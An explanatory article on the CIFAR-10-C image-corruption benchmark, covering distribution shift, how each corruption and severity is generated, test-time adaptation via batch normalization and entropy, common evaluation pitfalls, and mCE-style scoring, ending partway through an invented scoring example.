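# CIFAR-10-C and gradually drifting corruption streams as tests of robustness and adaptation

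## What the benchmark asks of an image classifier

CIFAR-10-C is a collection of small photographs damaged with computer-generated noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Researchers use it to measure how much accuracy an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories) loses when its inputs look worse than its training pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* as a small version of their main benchmark, ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C has fifteen corruption types, including Gaussian noise, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities from 1 (mildest) to 5 (strongest). This gives 75 conditions, each a combination of one type and one severity.

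The same images can also form a stream in a fixed order, and the classifier must label each image as it arrives. In a gradual stream, the severity changes in small steps, and the type of damage changes only while the damage is mild, or by blending two types. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the real-world example of traffic-camera lenses, which wear slowly and gradually degrade the picture.

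### CIFAR-10 and the classifier

The uncorrupted images come from CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew from a much larger collection of tiny images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images, and the test set has 10,000, with 1,000 from each class. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a program reads an image as a list of 3,072 numbers.

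CIFAR-10-C has 75 conditions, each a corrupted copy of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, for a total of 750,000 images. The training images stay clean. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions, because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is.

A classifier *f* takes the 3,072 numbers and computes ten raw scores, z₁ to z₁₀, one per class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

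$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{10} e^{z_k}}$$

The classifier outputs a probability for each class and predicts the class with the largest. The error rate is the share of test images whose predicted class differs from the label, and accuracy is the remaining share. Because the ten classes are equally common in the test set, a program that answered "frog" every time would have an error rate of 90%. Krizhevsky lists error rates of 18% for an early neural network and 11% when altered copies of the training images were added. For a present-day reference point, *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists an error rate of 5.22% (94.78% accuracy) on clean images for a WideResNet-28-10 network with ordinary training.

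*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, accepts softmax probabilities as a reasonable measure of a classifier's confidence but notes that modern networks are usually overconfident, meaning that they are right less often than their probabilities imply. For example, when an overconfident network gives a probability of 0.9, it is right less than nine times in ten.

### Three ways for data to shift

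An error rate of 5.22% on clean test images estimates how often a classifier will be wrong on other images of the same kind. That estimate is no longer justified under a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Let *x* be an image, *y* its label, and *p*ₛ and *p*ₜ the probabilities in training (the source) and in use (the target).

In a covariate shift the inputs change and the relation between input and label does not. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, state it as

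$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x).$$

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, trace such shifts to causes like a faulty camera that blurs images, more rain or fog than the designers allowed for, or night-time use of a vision model trained only on daytime images.

In a label shift, the class frequencies *p*(*y*) change, but the distribution of images within each class, *p*(*x* | *y*), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses diagnosis as a typical example because diseases cause symptoms. During an epidemic more people are ill, but the disease causes the same symptoms as before. A CIFAR-10 classifier installed at a harbour would face a label shift, since far more than a tenth of its images would show ships.

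Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean, so *p*(*y* | *x*) changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. For example, Krizhevsky counts SUVs as automobiles. If a road agency reclassified them as trucks, the photographs would stay the same, but the correct label for some of them would change.

CIFAR-10-C produces only covariate shift, meaning that the images change but the relation between image and label does not. Each condition has the same 10,000 scenes as the clean test set, 1,000 per class, and each damaged image keeps the label of its original. However, it is partly an assumption that the relation between image and label survives the damage. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) explicitly assumes that the label has the same conditional distribution given the damaged image as given the clean one. This is safe when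 a picture of a horse is made slightly brighter, but strong noise on a 32 × 32 image can wipe out the few pixels that separate a cat from a dog. The label is then still "cat" although the image no longer contains the evidence for it, so some of the errors at severity 5 may be unavoidable for any classifier.

The restriction to covariate shift also makes the benchmark tractable for methods that work without labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example of a shift that such methods cannot handle. All cats are now called "dogs" and all dogs "cats", but the pictures stay the same. A program with access to only the pictures could neither detect this change nor correct for it.

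### Average damage and damage chosen by an adversary

"Robustness" has two common meanings in this literature, and a classifier can do well on one and fail completely on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big]$$

Each test takes a clean image *x* with label *y* from the source distribution 𝒟, applies a corruption *c*, and checks whether the prediction *f*(*c*(*x*)) equals *y*. The probability ℙ of a match is the accuracy under that corruption, and the expectation 𝔼 averages this accuracy over the set *C* of corruptions. In principle, the expectation weights each corruption by its real-world frequency. A plain average over the benchmark weights all 75 conditions equally, although they would not occur equally often in images from any real camera.

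Against this they set adversarial robustness, which they write as a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \; \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

Here δ is a list of changes to the 3,072 pixel values, ‖δ‖ₚ measures its overall size, and *b* is a small limit on that size. An adversary looks for the change within that limit that most harms this particular classifier. As written, the formula uses one δ for all images, but attacks in practice usually search for a new δ for each image, which is even harder to withstand.

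*RobustBench* reports that a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% accuracy on clean images scores 73.46% on CIFAR-10-C and 0.0% under adversarial attack. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) found that the same network still classified 27.08% of images correctly even in the hardest of the 75 conditions, impulse noise at severity 5. The program that generates the noise uses no information about the classifier, whereas an attacker tailors every change to it. A good score on CIFAR-10-C is therefore evidence that a classifier can handle bad weather and cheap cameras, but not that it can withstand an attack.

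### Accuracy, adaptation and alarms

Researchers use the corrupted images to study three questions. The oldest is whether a fixed model stays accurate. In this setting, which Schneider and colleagues call the ad hoc scenario, the model classifies each image independently, so the order of the images cannot affect the score. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's test, the fixed network's accuracy, averaged over the fifteen corruption types, fell from 86.90% at severity 1 to 56.49% at severity 5.

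Other researchers ask whether a model does better if it adapts during the test, using only the unlabelled test images. Schneider and colleagues argue that the ad hoc scenario, which doesn't allow adaptation, is often too strict, since a car in a sandstorm records the same weather in frame after frame and its model could use those frames to adapt. The simplest form of adaptation, which recomputes a few internal averages from the current batch of images, raised accuracy in Guha Majumdar and Saha's test to 90.37% at severity 1 and 79.56% at severity 5. Once a model adapts, its answer to one image can depend on the images that came with it or before it, so the order of the stream can affect the results.

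The remaining question is whether an alarm detects the change, and how soon. Hodge and colleagues explain that this matters in safety-critical machines such as self-driving cars because the engineers' argument that the machine is safe covers only the operating conditions they specified. Somebody therefore has to know when the machine has left those conditions.

An alarm can correctly detect a change in the inputs while the classifier remains accurate. For instance, Guha Majumdar and Saha's fixed network kept at least 90% accuracy under the brightness corruption at severities 1 to 3. An alarm there would have detected a real shift that did very little harm. Alarm scores and classifier scores are therefore not interchangeable, even on the same stream.

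### Batch normalization

Most of the adaptation methods that researchers test on CIFAR-10-C make use of one component of the network. A deep network works in layers, each of which turns its input into a set of internal signals, or activations, and passes them on. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, were trying to speed up training. As the early layers learn, the signals that reach the later layers keep changing in scale, and the later layers have to keep readjusting. Their remedy was to bring every signal back to a standard scale before passing it on. For an activation *a* the computation is

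$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad a' = \gamma\,\hat{a} + \beta.$$

The left-hand step subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation. Here σ² is the variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The right-hand step applies a learned scale γ and shift β, which let the network undo the standardization where that helps.

During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images, which makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy did not want this dependence in a finished model, so after training they replaced the batch values with fixed estimates for the whole training set.

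| Quantity | Origin in training | In a fixed model | In an adapting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ and σ² | Estimated from the training images | Stored values | Can be recomputed from the current test batch |
| γ and β | Learned with the help of labels | Stored values | Stay as stored, or change in small learning steps |
| ε | Constant set by the designer | Same constant | Same constant |

The stored mean and variance describe clean images, and corruption can make them wrong. For example, if an activation has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 2, a clean image that produces the value 4 is standardized to (4 − 2)/2 = 1, ignoring ε. Fog reduces contrast, so over a batch of foggy images the activation might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the same scene might produce 1.5. The stored values then give (1.5 − 2)/2 = −0.25, so the later layers receive a negative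 value instead of a positive one. The foggy batch's own mean and standard deviation, which can be computed without labels, give (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1, the same as for the clean image.

The repair works perfectly in the example because the fog changes only the mean and the spread. Schneider and colleagues suggest that much of the effect of real corruptions on a network is also a change in mean and spread, and the accuracy gain from 56.49% to 79.56% at severity 5 fits their view. But 79.56% is still about 15 points below the network's accuracy on clean images, so the repair is only partial.

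Recomputing μ and σ² takes only arithmetic, but changing γ and β is learning, which requires a quantity to improve. That quantity cannot be the error rate, because computing it requires labels and none are available.

### Prediction entropy

The usual substitute is prediction entropy, a measure of how undecided a classifier's output is. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, use Shannon's formula,

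$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{10} p_c \log p_c,$$

here with ten classes and with natural logarithms. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.991 and each of the other nine classes 0.001. The cat term contributes 0.991 × 0.009 ≈ 0.009, and the other nine contribute 0.001 × 6.908 ≈ 0.007 each, for a total of about 0.07. A completely undecided classifier gives every class 0.1. Each term is then 0.1 × 2.303, and the entropy is 2.30, the highest value possible with ten classes. An even split between "cat" and "dog", with nothing for the rest, lies in between at 0.69.

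Entropy is calculated from the output probabilities alone, so it can be measured on a stream of unlabelled images. Wang and colleagues found on CIFAR-100-C, the companion benchmark with a hundred classes, that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates and that entropy rose with the strength of the corruption. Their method therefore adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy of the predictions on each test batch. Bar and colleagues use entropy to detect when the stream has shifted away from clean images. They record the entropies that a model produces on clean images and test whether those in the stream still follow the same distribution.

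The connection holds on average but can fail on any single image. If the picture with 0.991 for "cat" actually shows a dog, the prediction's entropy is still 0.07, and a method that rewards confidence will reinforce the mistake. Bar and colleagues point to the extreme case of a classifier that puts all its probability on the same class for every image. Its entropy is zero, the best possible score, but it would be wrong on 90% of CIFAR-10 images.

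## How the corrupted images are made

Each corruption type has a short program that takes a clean photograph and a severity and returns a corrupted copy. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the programs for CIFAR-10-C as make_cifar_c.py in their hendrycks/robustness repository. YAMLE, a Python library, includes an adapted copy that lists the settings for CIFAR-10-C next to those for ImageNet-C.

Most of the programs first divide the pixel values, which run from 0 (none of a colour) to 255 (as much as possible), by 255. They then damage the image, clip the result by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and multiply by 255. Many of the programs also draw random numbers, so two images at the same severity do not get identical damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich added this variation because real damage also varies at a fixed intensity.

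### Noise

Gaussian noise resembles the grain in pictures taken in poor light. The program adds a random number to every colour value *x*:

$$x' = \operatorname{clip}(x + \sigma\varepsilon,\; 0,\; 1), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here ε is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the strength of the noise. In CIFAR-10-C, σ is 0.04 at severity 1 and 0.10 at severity 5, or 10.2 and 25.5 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows one orange pixel at both severities, using the same draws to make them easy to compare, although the program makes new draws each time.

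| Colour | Clean value | Draw ε | Severity 1 | Severity 5 before clipping | Severity 5 after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 240 | 1.2 | 252.2 | 270.6 | 255 |
| Green | 128 | 0.8 | 136.2 | 148.4 | 148.4 |
| Blue | 20 | −1.4 | 5.7 | −15.7 | 0 |

At severity 5, the red and blue values fall outside the range that an image file can hold, so clipping sets them to the nearest limit. Clipping therefore removes part of the noise in very bright and very dark areas. A value of 240 hits the upper limit in about 7% of draws at severity 1 and about 28% at severity 5, while a value of 128 almost never does.

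Shot noise imitates the fact that light arrives in separate particles, so that a sensor counts a few more or a few less than expected:

$$x' = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{n}{\lambda},\; 0,\; 1\right), \qquad n \sim \operatorname{Poisson}(\lambda x)$$

One can read λ as the number of particles that a pixel value of 1 stands for. Before clipping, the noise has a standard deviation of √(*x*/λ), so it is zero for black pixels and grows with brightness. λ falls from 500 at severity 1 to 50 at severity 5, which raises the standard deviation for a mid-grey pixel (*x* = 0.5) from 0.03 to 0.10.

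Impulse noise overwrites randomly chosen colour values with 0 or 255, as errors in transmitted bits might. It overwrites 1% of the values at severity 1 and 7% at severity 5. Although 7% is only about 215 of an image's 3,072 values, impulse noise at severity 5 was the hardest of the 75 conditions for Guha Majumdar and Saha's fixed network.

### Blur

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a small disc around it, as an out-of-focus lens does. The disc's radius grows from 0.3 to 1.5 pixels as severity increases. Up to severity 3, the radius is at most half a pixel, so the disc contains only the pixel itself, and all the blur comes from a step that softens the disc's edge.

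Frosted-glass blur smooths the image slightly, swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour, and smooths again. Motion blur smears the image along a line at a random angle, as if the camera had moved. Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject by averaging the image with enlarged copies of itself. The largest copy is about 5% bigger than the original at severity 1 and about 25% bigger at severity 5.

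### Weather

For snow, the program generates random specks, enlarges them, keeps only the brightest and smears them in one direction so they look like falling flakes. It then whitens the photograph a little and adds the flakes twice, the second time rotated by 180 degrees.

Frost blends a random piece of a real picture of ice crystals into the photograph. At severity 1, the program adds the ice at 20% strength to the photograph at full strength. At severity 5, it adds the ice at 45% strength to the photograph at 75% strength. YAMLE's code lists six ice pictures, but its random choice can return only the first five.

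Fog adds a random cloud pattern, different for each image, and rescales the sum to fit the original range. The rescaling also reduces the scene's contrast. In a photograph whose brightest value is 1, differences between pixels shrink to about 83% of their original size at severity 1 and to 40% at severity 5. Brightness, the mildest of the group, adds between 0.05 and 0.3 to the lightness of each pixel without changing its hue.

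### Digital damage

The contrast program pulls every value towards the image's own mean *m* for that colour:

$$x' = \operatorname{clip}\big(m + c\,(x - m),\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

At severity 1 (*c* = 0.75), a value 0.2 above the mean ends up 0.15 above it. At severity 5 (*c* = 0.15), it ends up only 0.03 above, and the picture is almost uniform.

The elastic transform stretches and shifts small regions of the image. Pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again, which replaces detail with blocks. The shrunken copy is 30 × 30 pixels at severity 1 and 20 × 20 at severity 5. JPEG compression, which is lossy, saves the image and reads it back with the resulting artefacts. The quality setting falls from 80 at severity 1 to 40 at severity 5.

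### Four types for validation

Hendrycks and Dietterich made one extra type per group so that researchers can choose a method's settings without using the fifteen test types.

- **Speckle noise** resembles Gaussian noise, but its strength is proportional to the value of the pixel.
- **Gaussian blur** averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives the nearest ones the most weight.
- **Spatter** covers parts of the image with drops, which are water at severities 1 to 3 and mud at 4 and 5.
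- **Saturate** changes how colourful the image is.

The saturate corruption weakens colours at severities 1 and 2 and strengthens them at severities 3 to 5, so its settings do not form a single scale from mild to strong. The program multiplies the colour saturation by 0.3 at severity 1 and 0.1 at severity 2, which makes the picture nearly grey. At severities 3, 4 and 5 it multiplies by 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which makes the colours too strong. A stream that moved from severity 2 to severity 3 would therefore jump from nearly grey pictures to oversaturated ones.

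### What a severity step means

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the five settings separately for each type and each data set. These are the values for three of the types:

| Type and parameter | Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ | CIFAR-10-C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian noise, σ | ImageNet-C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise, λ | CIFAR-10-C | 500 | 250 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
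| Shot noise, λ | ImageNet-C | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Contrast, *c* | CIFAR-10-C | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Contrast, *c* | ImageNet-C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C lies between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C, and contrast at severity 3 in CIFAR-10-C is the same as at severity 1 in ImageNet-C. The CIFAR-10-C settings are probably gentler because a 32 × 32 image has far fewer pixels over which noise can average out. Severity 5 therefore represents different amounts of damage in the two benchmarks.

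The steps are also uneven within CIFAR-10-C. For Gaussian noise, σ rises by 0.02 in each of the first two steps and by 0.01 in each of the last two. *MEMO* (2021), a paper on adapting a model to single test images, gives the error rates of an unadapted 26-layer network for every condition. Six of the types show how differently the severities behave (errors in percent):

| Corruption type | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
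|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 20.8 | 30.1 | 40.0 | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| Glass blur | 38.9 | 38.3 | 37.3 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Motion blur | 11.8 | 15.3 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 24.5 |
| Brightness | 9.4 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Contrast | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 29.7 |
| Elastic transform | 13.1 | 12.9 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 25.6 |

The mildest glass blur causes more errors than the strongest brightness or contrast corruption. The mean corruption error (mCE) is meant to correct for such differences by dividing a model's errors by a reference model's errors.

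The settings explain most of the odd patterns in the table. The glass-blur program swaps pixels in one round at severities 1 to 3 and in two rounds at 4 and 5, and the error rises by more than ten points between severities 3 and 4. Within each range, only the smoothing increases, and the error falls slightly. For motion blur, severities 3 and 4 differ only in how far the program follows the tail of the smear, and the extra length adds almost nothing. The elastic transform combines a stretch of the whole image, which weakens as severity rises, with local distortions, which are absent at severity 1 and then grow. For contrast, the last step halves *c* and adds 12.9 points of error, more than the previous three steps combined.

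A fixed set of severity settings can also miss part of the range of corruption. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) measured how much each ImageNet-C image had visibly changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. For defocus blur, ImageNet-C had no images below 0.2 or above 0.8, so a test on its five settings misses both faint and extreme blur. CIFAR-10-C also uses five fixed settings, so a smoother increase in corruption requires generating intermediate strengths or blending images.

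How hard a corruption is depends on the classifier as well as the image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared an ordinarily trained network with one trained on images with added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1). On the contrast corruption at severity 3, the ordinary network classified 93.67% of images correctly and the noise-trained one 63.71%. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) sorted the corruption types into easy, medium and hard by the accuracy of the source model, which is the classifier before any adaptation. Impulse noise was hard on CIFAR-10-C but easy on CIFAR-100-C, where pixelation was hard instead.

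Newer benchmarks sometimes check that their severity levels are in order. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests programs that look for missing people in aerial photographs, pairs corruptions with an image statistic that must move in one direction from each severity to the next. The check uses the same 20 photographs throughout, so differences in content cannot hide a faulty step. Such a check can catch a step that goes the wrong way, like the change of direction in saturate. It cannot make severity 3 of one corruption type as damaging as severity 3 of another, or link a severity to a real event. *AegisBench* states that its levels cover a range from mild to severe and do not come from measurements of real incidents.

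### The released files

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, released the finished images as one array per corruption type. Each array holds 50,000 images, starting with all 10,000 test images at severity 1, then the same images at severity 2, and so on through severity 5. The file labels.npy contains the labels for all the arrays.

The download includes the validation types, so it contains

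$$19 \text{ types} \times 5 \text{ severities} \times 10{,}000 \text{ photographs} = 950{,}000 \text{ images.}$$

Of the 950,000 corrupted images, 750,000 belong to the fifteen test types and 200,000 to the four validation types. Each image takes up 3,072 bytes, one for each colour value, so the full set takes up 2.9 gigabytes, which matches the size of the archive. The set does not include the clean images, so researchers who report results at "severity 0" use the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

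### The same photographs in every condition

Every condition uses the same 10,000 photographs, so a difference in results between fog and snow cannot come from one of them having easier pictures. But the 750,000 predictions carry much less information than predictions on 750,000 different photographs would. If a classifier mislabels the clean version of an unusual deer picture, it will probably mislabel most of the 75 corrupted versions too.

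A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Let *p* be the average accuracy, and let ρ be the correlation between being right on one version of a photograph and being right on another. If ρ is the same for every pair of conditions, and accuracy doesn't vary much between them, the standard error of the average is about

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{10{,}000} \cdot \frac{1 + 74\rho}{75}}.$$

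The standard network has 73.46% accuracy on RobustBench. The standard error of that figure would be 0.05 percentage points if the versions of each photograph were independent (ρ = 0). With ρ = 0.3, a moderate value chosen for illustration, it would be 0.25 points, five times as large. With ρ = 1, it would be 0.44 points, the same as for a single condition. Resampling whole photographs, keeping all 75 versions of each together, gives a better estimate.

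The problem also affects tests that count conditions instead of images. Guha Majumdar and Saha compared adapted and unadapted accuracy across the 75 conditions and found a *p*-value below 10⁻¹² for each method. Their test treats the conditions as independent, although all 75 use the same photographs and many are neighbouring severities of one corruption type. Adaptation did help in their test, with average gains of 12 to 13 percentage points, but the *p*-values exaggerate how much independent evidence there is.

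Using the same photographs to set up a method and to test it can also bias the results. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested EATA, a method that first estimates which of the network's parameters matter most on clean images. They made this estimate with 4,000 clean images from the CIFAR-10 test set, and corrupted copies of those images then appeared in every condition. The overlap probably made little difference, since EATA's results were on average within 0.09 points of those of a simpler method that needed no such estimate. Using training images for the estimate would have avoided the overlap.

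### Common faults

Many mistakes with CIFAR-10-C produce a believable number and no error message. In each corruption's array, the images at severity *s* occupy positions 10,000(*s* − 1) up to but not including 10,000*s*, counting from zero. The loading code in galilai-group's *Source code for stable_datasets.images.cifar10_c* selects this range. Someone who takes the first 10,000 images for severity 5 is testing severity 1, and the labels still match because the photographs have the same order in every block. For Guha Majumdar and Saha's fixed network, this mistake would turn an accuracy of 56.49% into 86.90%. A similar mistake is easy to make with TorchUncertainty, a library for measuring how reliable a model's confidence is, because it loads all corruption types at severity 1 by default.

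Papers also cause confusion by averaging over different sets of corruption types. The main benchmark has fifteen types, but *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) averages over all nineteen and describes this as standard practice. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) mentions nineteen types but lists fifteen. The same ambiguity exists for ImageNet-C, though *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) specifies that its averages cover 95 conditions, 75 from the main groups and 20 extra.

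A paper that averages results over fifteen corruption types needs to name them, because the fifteen are not always the same. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports CIFAR-10-C results on fifteen types, but speckle noise and Gaussian blur replace Gaussian noise and frost. Its ordinary WideResNet-28-10 averages 76.3% accuracy, against 73.46% for the network of the same design on RobustBench. Part of the gap may come from training, but the two averages would not be comparable even for an identical network.

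Wrong input scaling can do much more damage. The files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, but most networks expect rescaled values. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* gives a typical recipe, which is to divide by 255, subtract the training set's mean for each colour and divide by its standard deviation. For red these are 0.4914 and 0.2470, so a red value of 128 becomes (0.502 − 0.4914)/0.2470 ≈ 0.04. Without the division by 255, it becomes about 516. A fixed network will usually fail badly on such inputs. A network that recomputes its batch-normalization statistics can undo much of the error, because a wrong scale is a change in mean and spread, so the scaling mistake would look like a large gain from adaptation.

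Some researchers regenerate the images instead of downloading them, and small differences in software then change the test. The repository's instructions, available through Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommend using the released ImageNet-C files to keep evaluations deterministic and consistent. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, a network tested on ImageNet-C contrast at severity 3 scored 53.9% on freshly computed images and 42.0% on the released ones, apparently because the released files had been JPEG-compressed an extra time. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore treats the computed and released versions as separate corruptions.

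CIFAR-10-C avoids the compression problem because its arrays store the pixel values exactly, but other differences between versions remain. YAMLE replaced the original motion-blur routine to avoid depending on a particular image library. For glass blur, it swaps all the pixels at once, whereas the original code swapped them one by one, so the two versions scatter the pixels differently. Fixing the random numbers removes only some of the differences. TensorFlow's regenerated ImageNet-C has fixed randomness, but a later version still had to correct the order of cropping and resizing and the file encoding. For CIFAR-10-C, TensorFlow packages the original images. Instead of only fixing one seed for the whole data set, *AegisBench* derives the random numbers for each image from its identifier, corruption type and severity, so anyone can rebuild a single image, bit for bit, without generating the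 rest.

Tuning on the test types is the hardest fault for readers to detect, because papers rarely list the settings researchers tried and dropped. Someone who tries twenty learning rates on the fifteen test types and reports the best result has used the test labels to choose the learning rate. Tuning on the four validation types reduces this problem, but reporting an average over all nineteen brings it back, because the average includes the types used for tuning. The validation files also show the same 10,000 photographs as the test files, so tuning on them still exposes a method to the test pictures and their labels. It is cleaner to hold some CIFAR-10 training images out of training and run the four validation corruption programs on those.

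## Scoring a classifier that does not change

A fixed classifier's result on CIFAR-10-C starts from 76 error rates, one for the clean test set and one for each of the 75 conditions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model on the CIFAR-10 training images, without the test corruptions.
2. Measure its error rate on the clean test images, *E*_clean.
3. Measure its error rate *E*ₛ,꜀ for every severity *s* of every corruption type *c*.
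4. Combine the 75 corrupted error rates into one score or a few.

In the first step, Hendrycks and Dietterich allow cropping, mirroring and distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise. They ask anyone who trains on the test corruptions to say so clearly. The last step requires choosing how to combine the error rates, because two methods applied to the same error rates can rank two models in opposite orders.

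### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Some corruption types are much harder than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of a reference model. For ImageNet-C they chose AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. The corruption error of a model *f* on type *c* is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

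The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the fifteen corruption errors, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A model can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on any kind of image. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

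Its average over the fifteen types is the relative mCE.

Corruption error and relative corruption error can differ widely, as they do for JPEG compression. AlexNet's error rate is 43.5% on clean ImageNet pictures and 60.7% on compressed ones. ResNet-50, a deeper network from a few years later, has a clean error rate of 23.9% and a JPEG corruption error of 77, so its error rate on compressed pictures is about 0.77 × 60.7 = 46.7%. ResNet-50 is therefore better than AlexNet at classifying compressed pictures. But compression raises its error rate by 22.8 points, compared with 17.2 for AlexNet, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of about 133.

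The same thing happened across a whole generation of networks, as these ImageNet-C results from 2019 show:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Clean error and mCE both fell substantially from AlexNet to ResNet-50, while relative mCE rose to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed and that mCE fell mostly because accuracy had improved in general. Some newer designs, such as DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, improved on AlexNet by all three measures, and larger versions such as ResNeXt-101 improved further.

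That conclusion depends on counting losses in percentage points, which penalizes accurate models because they have more accuracy to lose. Averaged over the fifteen corruption types, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to about 21%, and ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to about 39%. The losses are similar in points (35 and 37), but AlexNet kept 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51%, so robustness had improved by that measure. Relative mCE is also only useful alongside the clean error, because a program that labels every CIFAR-10 image "frog" loses no accuracy under corruption and wins with a score of zero.

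Researchers still report mCE on ImageNet-C. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 66.5 for the same design trained with a modern recipe, and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a newer design.

On CIFAR-10-C, most papers instead give the plain mean error,

$$\bar{E}^f = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f,$$

or the mean accuracy. *RobustBench* ranks its entries this way. The main reason is probably convenience. The AlexNet errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published are for ImageNet-C, and no network has the same standing as a reference for CIFAR-10-C. A plain mean needs no reference, so two papers can compare their numbers without first agreeing on one. It is also a special case of mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any reference will do, even one with an error rate of 100%, and dividing by 100% leaves a model's own errors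 unchanged.

The choice of reference affects how much each corruption type counts in the mCE. The 26-layer network tested in *MEMO* has an average error rate of 36.6% under Gaussian noise and 11.0% under brightness. If it were the reference, cutting a classifier's error by one percentage point would lower its corruption error by 2.7 for noise and by 9.1 for brightness. A point of error on brightness, one of the mildest types, would then count more than three times as much in the mCE as a point on noise. The plain mean gives them equal weight, so the ranking tends to depend most on the hard types, which have the most room for improvement.

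### An invented example

Suppose a benchmark has only two corruption types. The error rates below are percentages averaged over the five severities, and the last two columns are scores relative to the reference model.

| Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Mean corrupted error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 50 | 15 | 32.5 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 8 | 24 | 12 | 18 | 64 | 60 |
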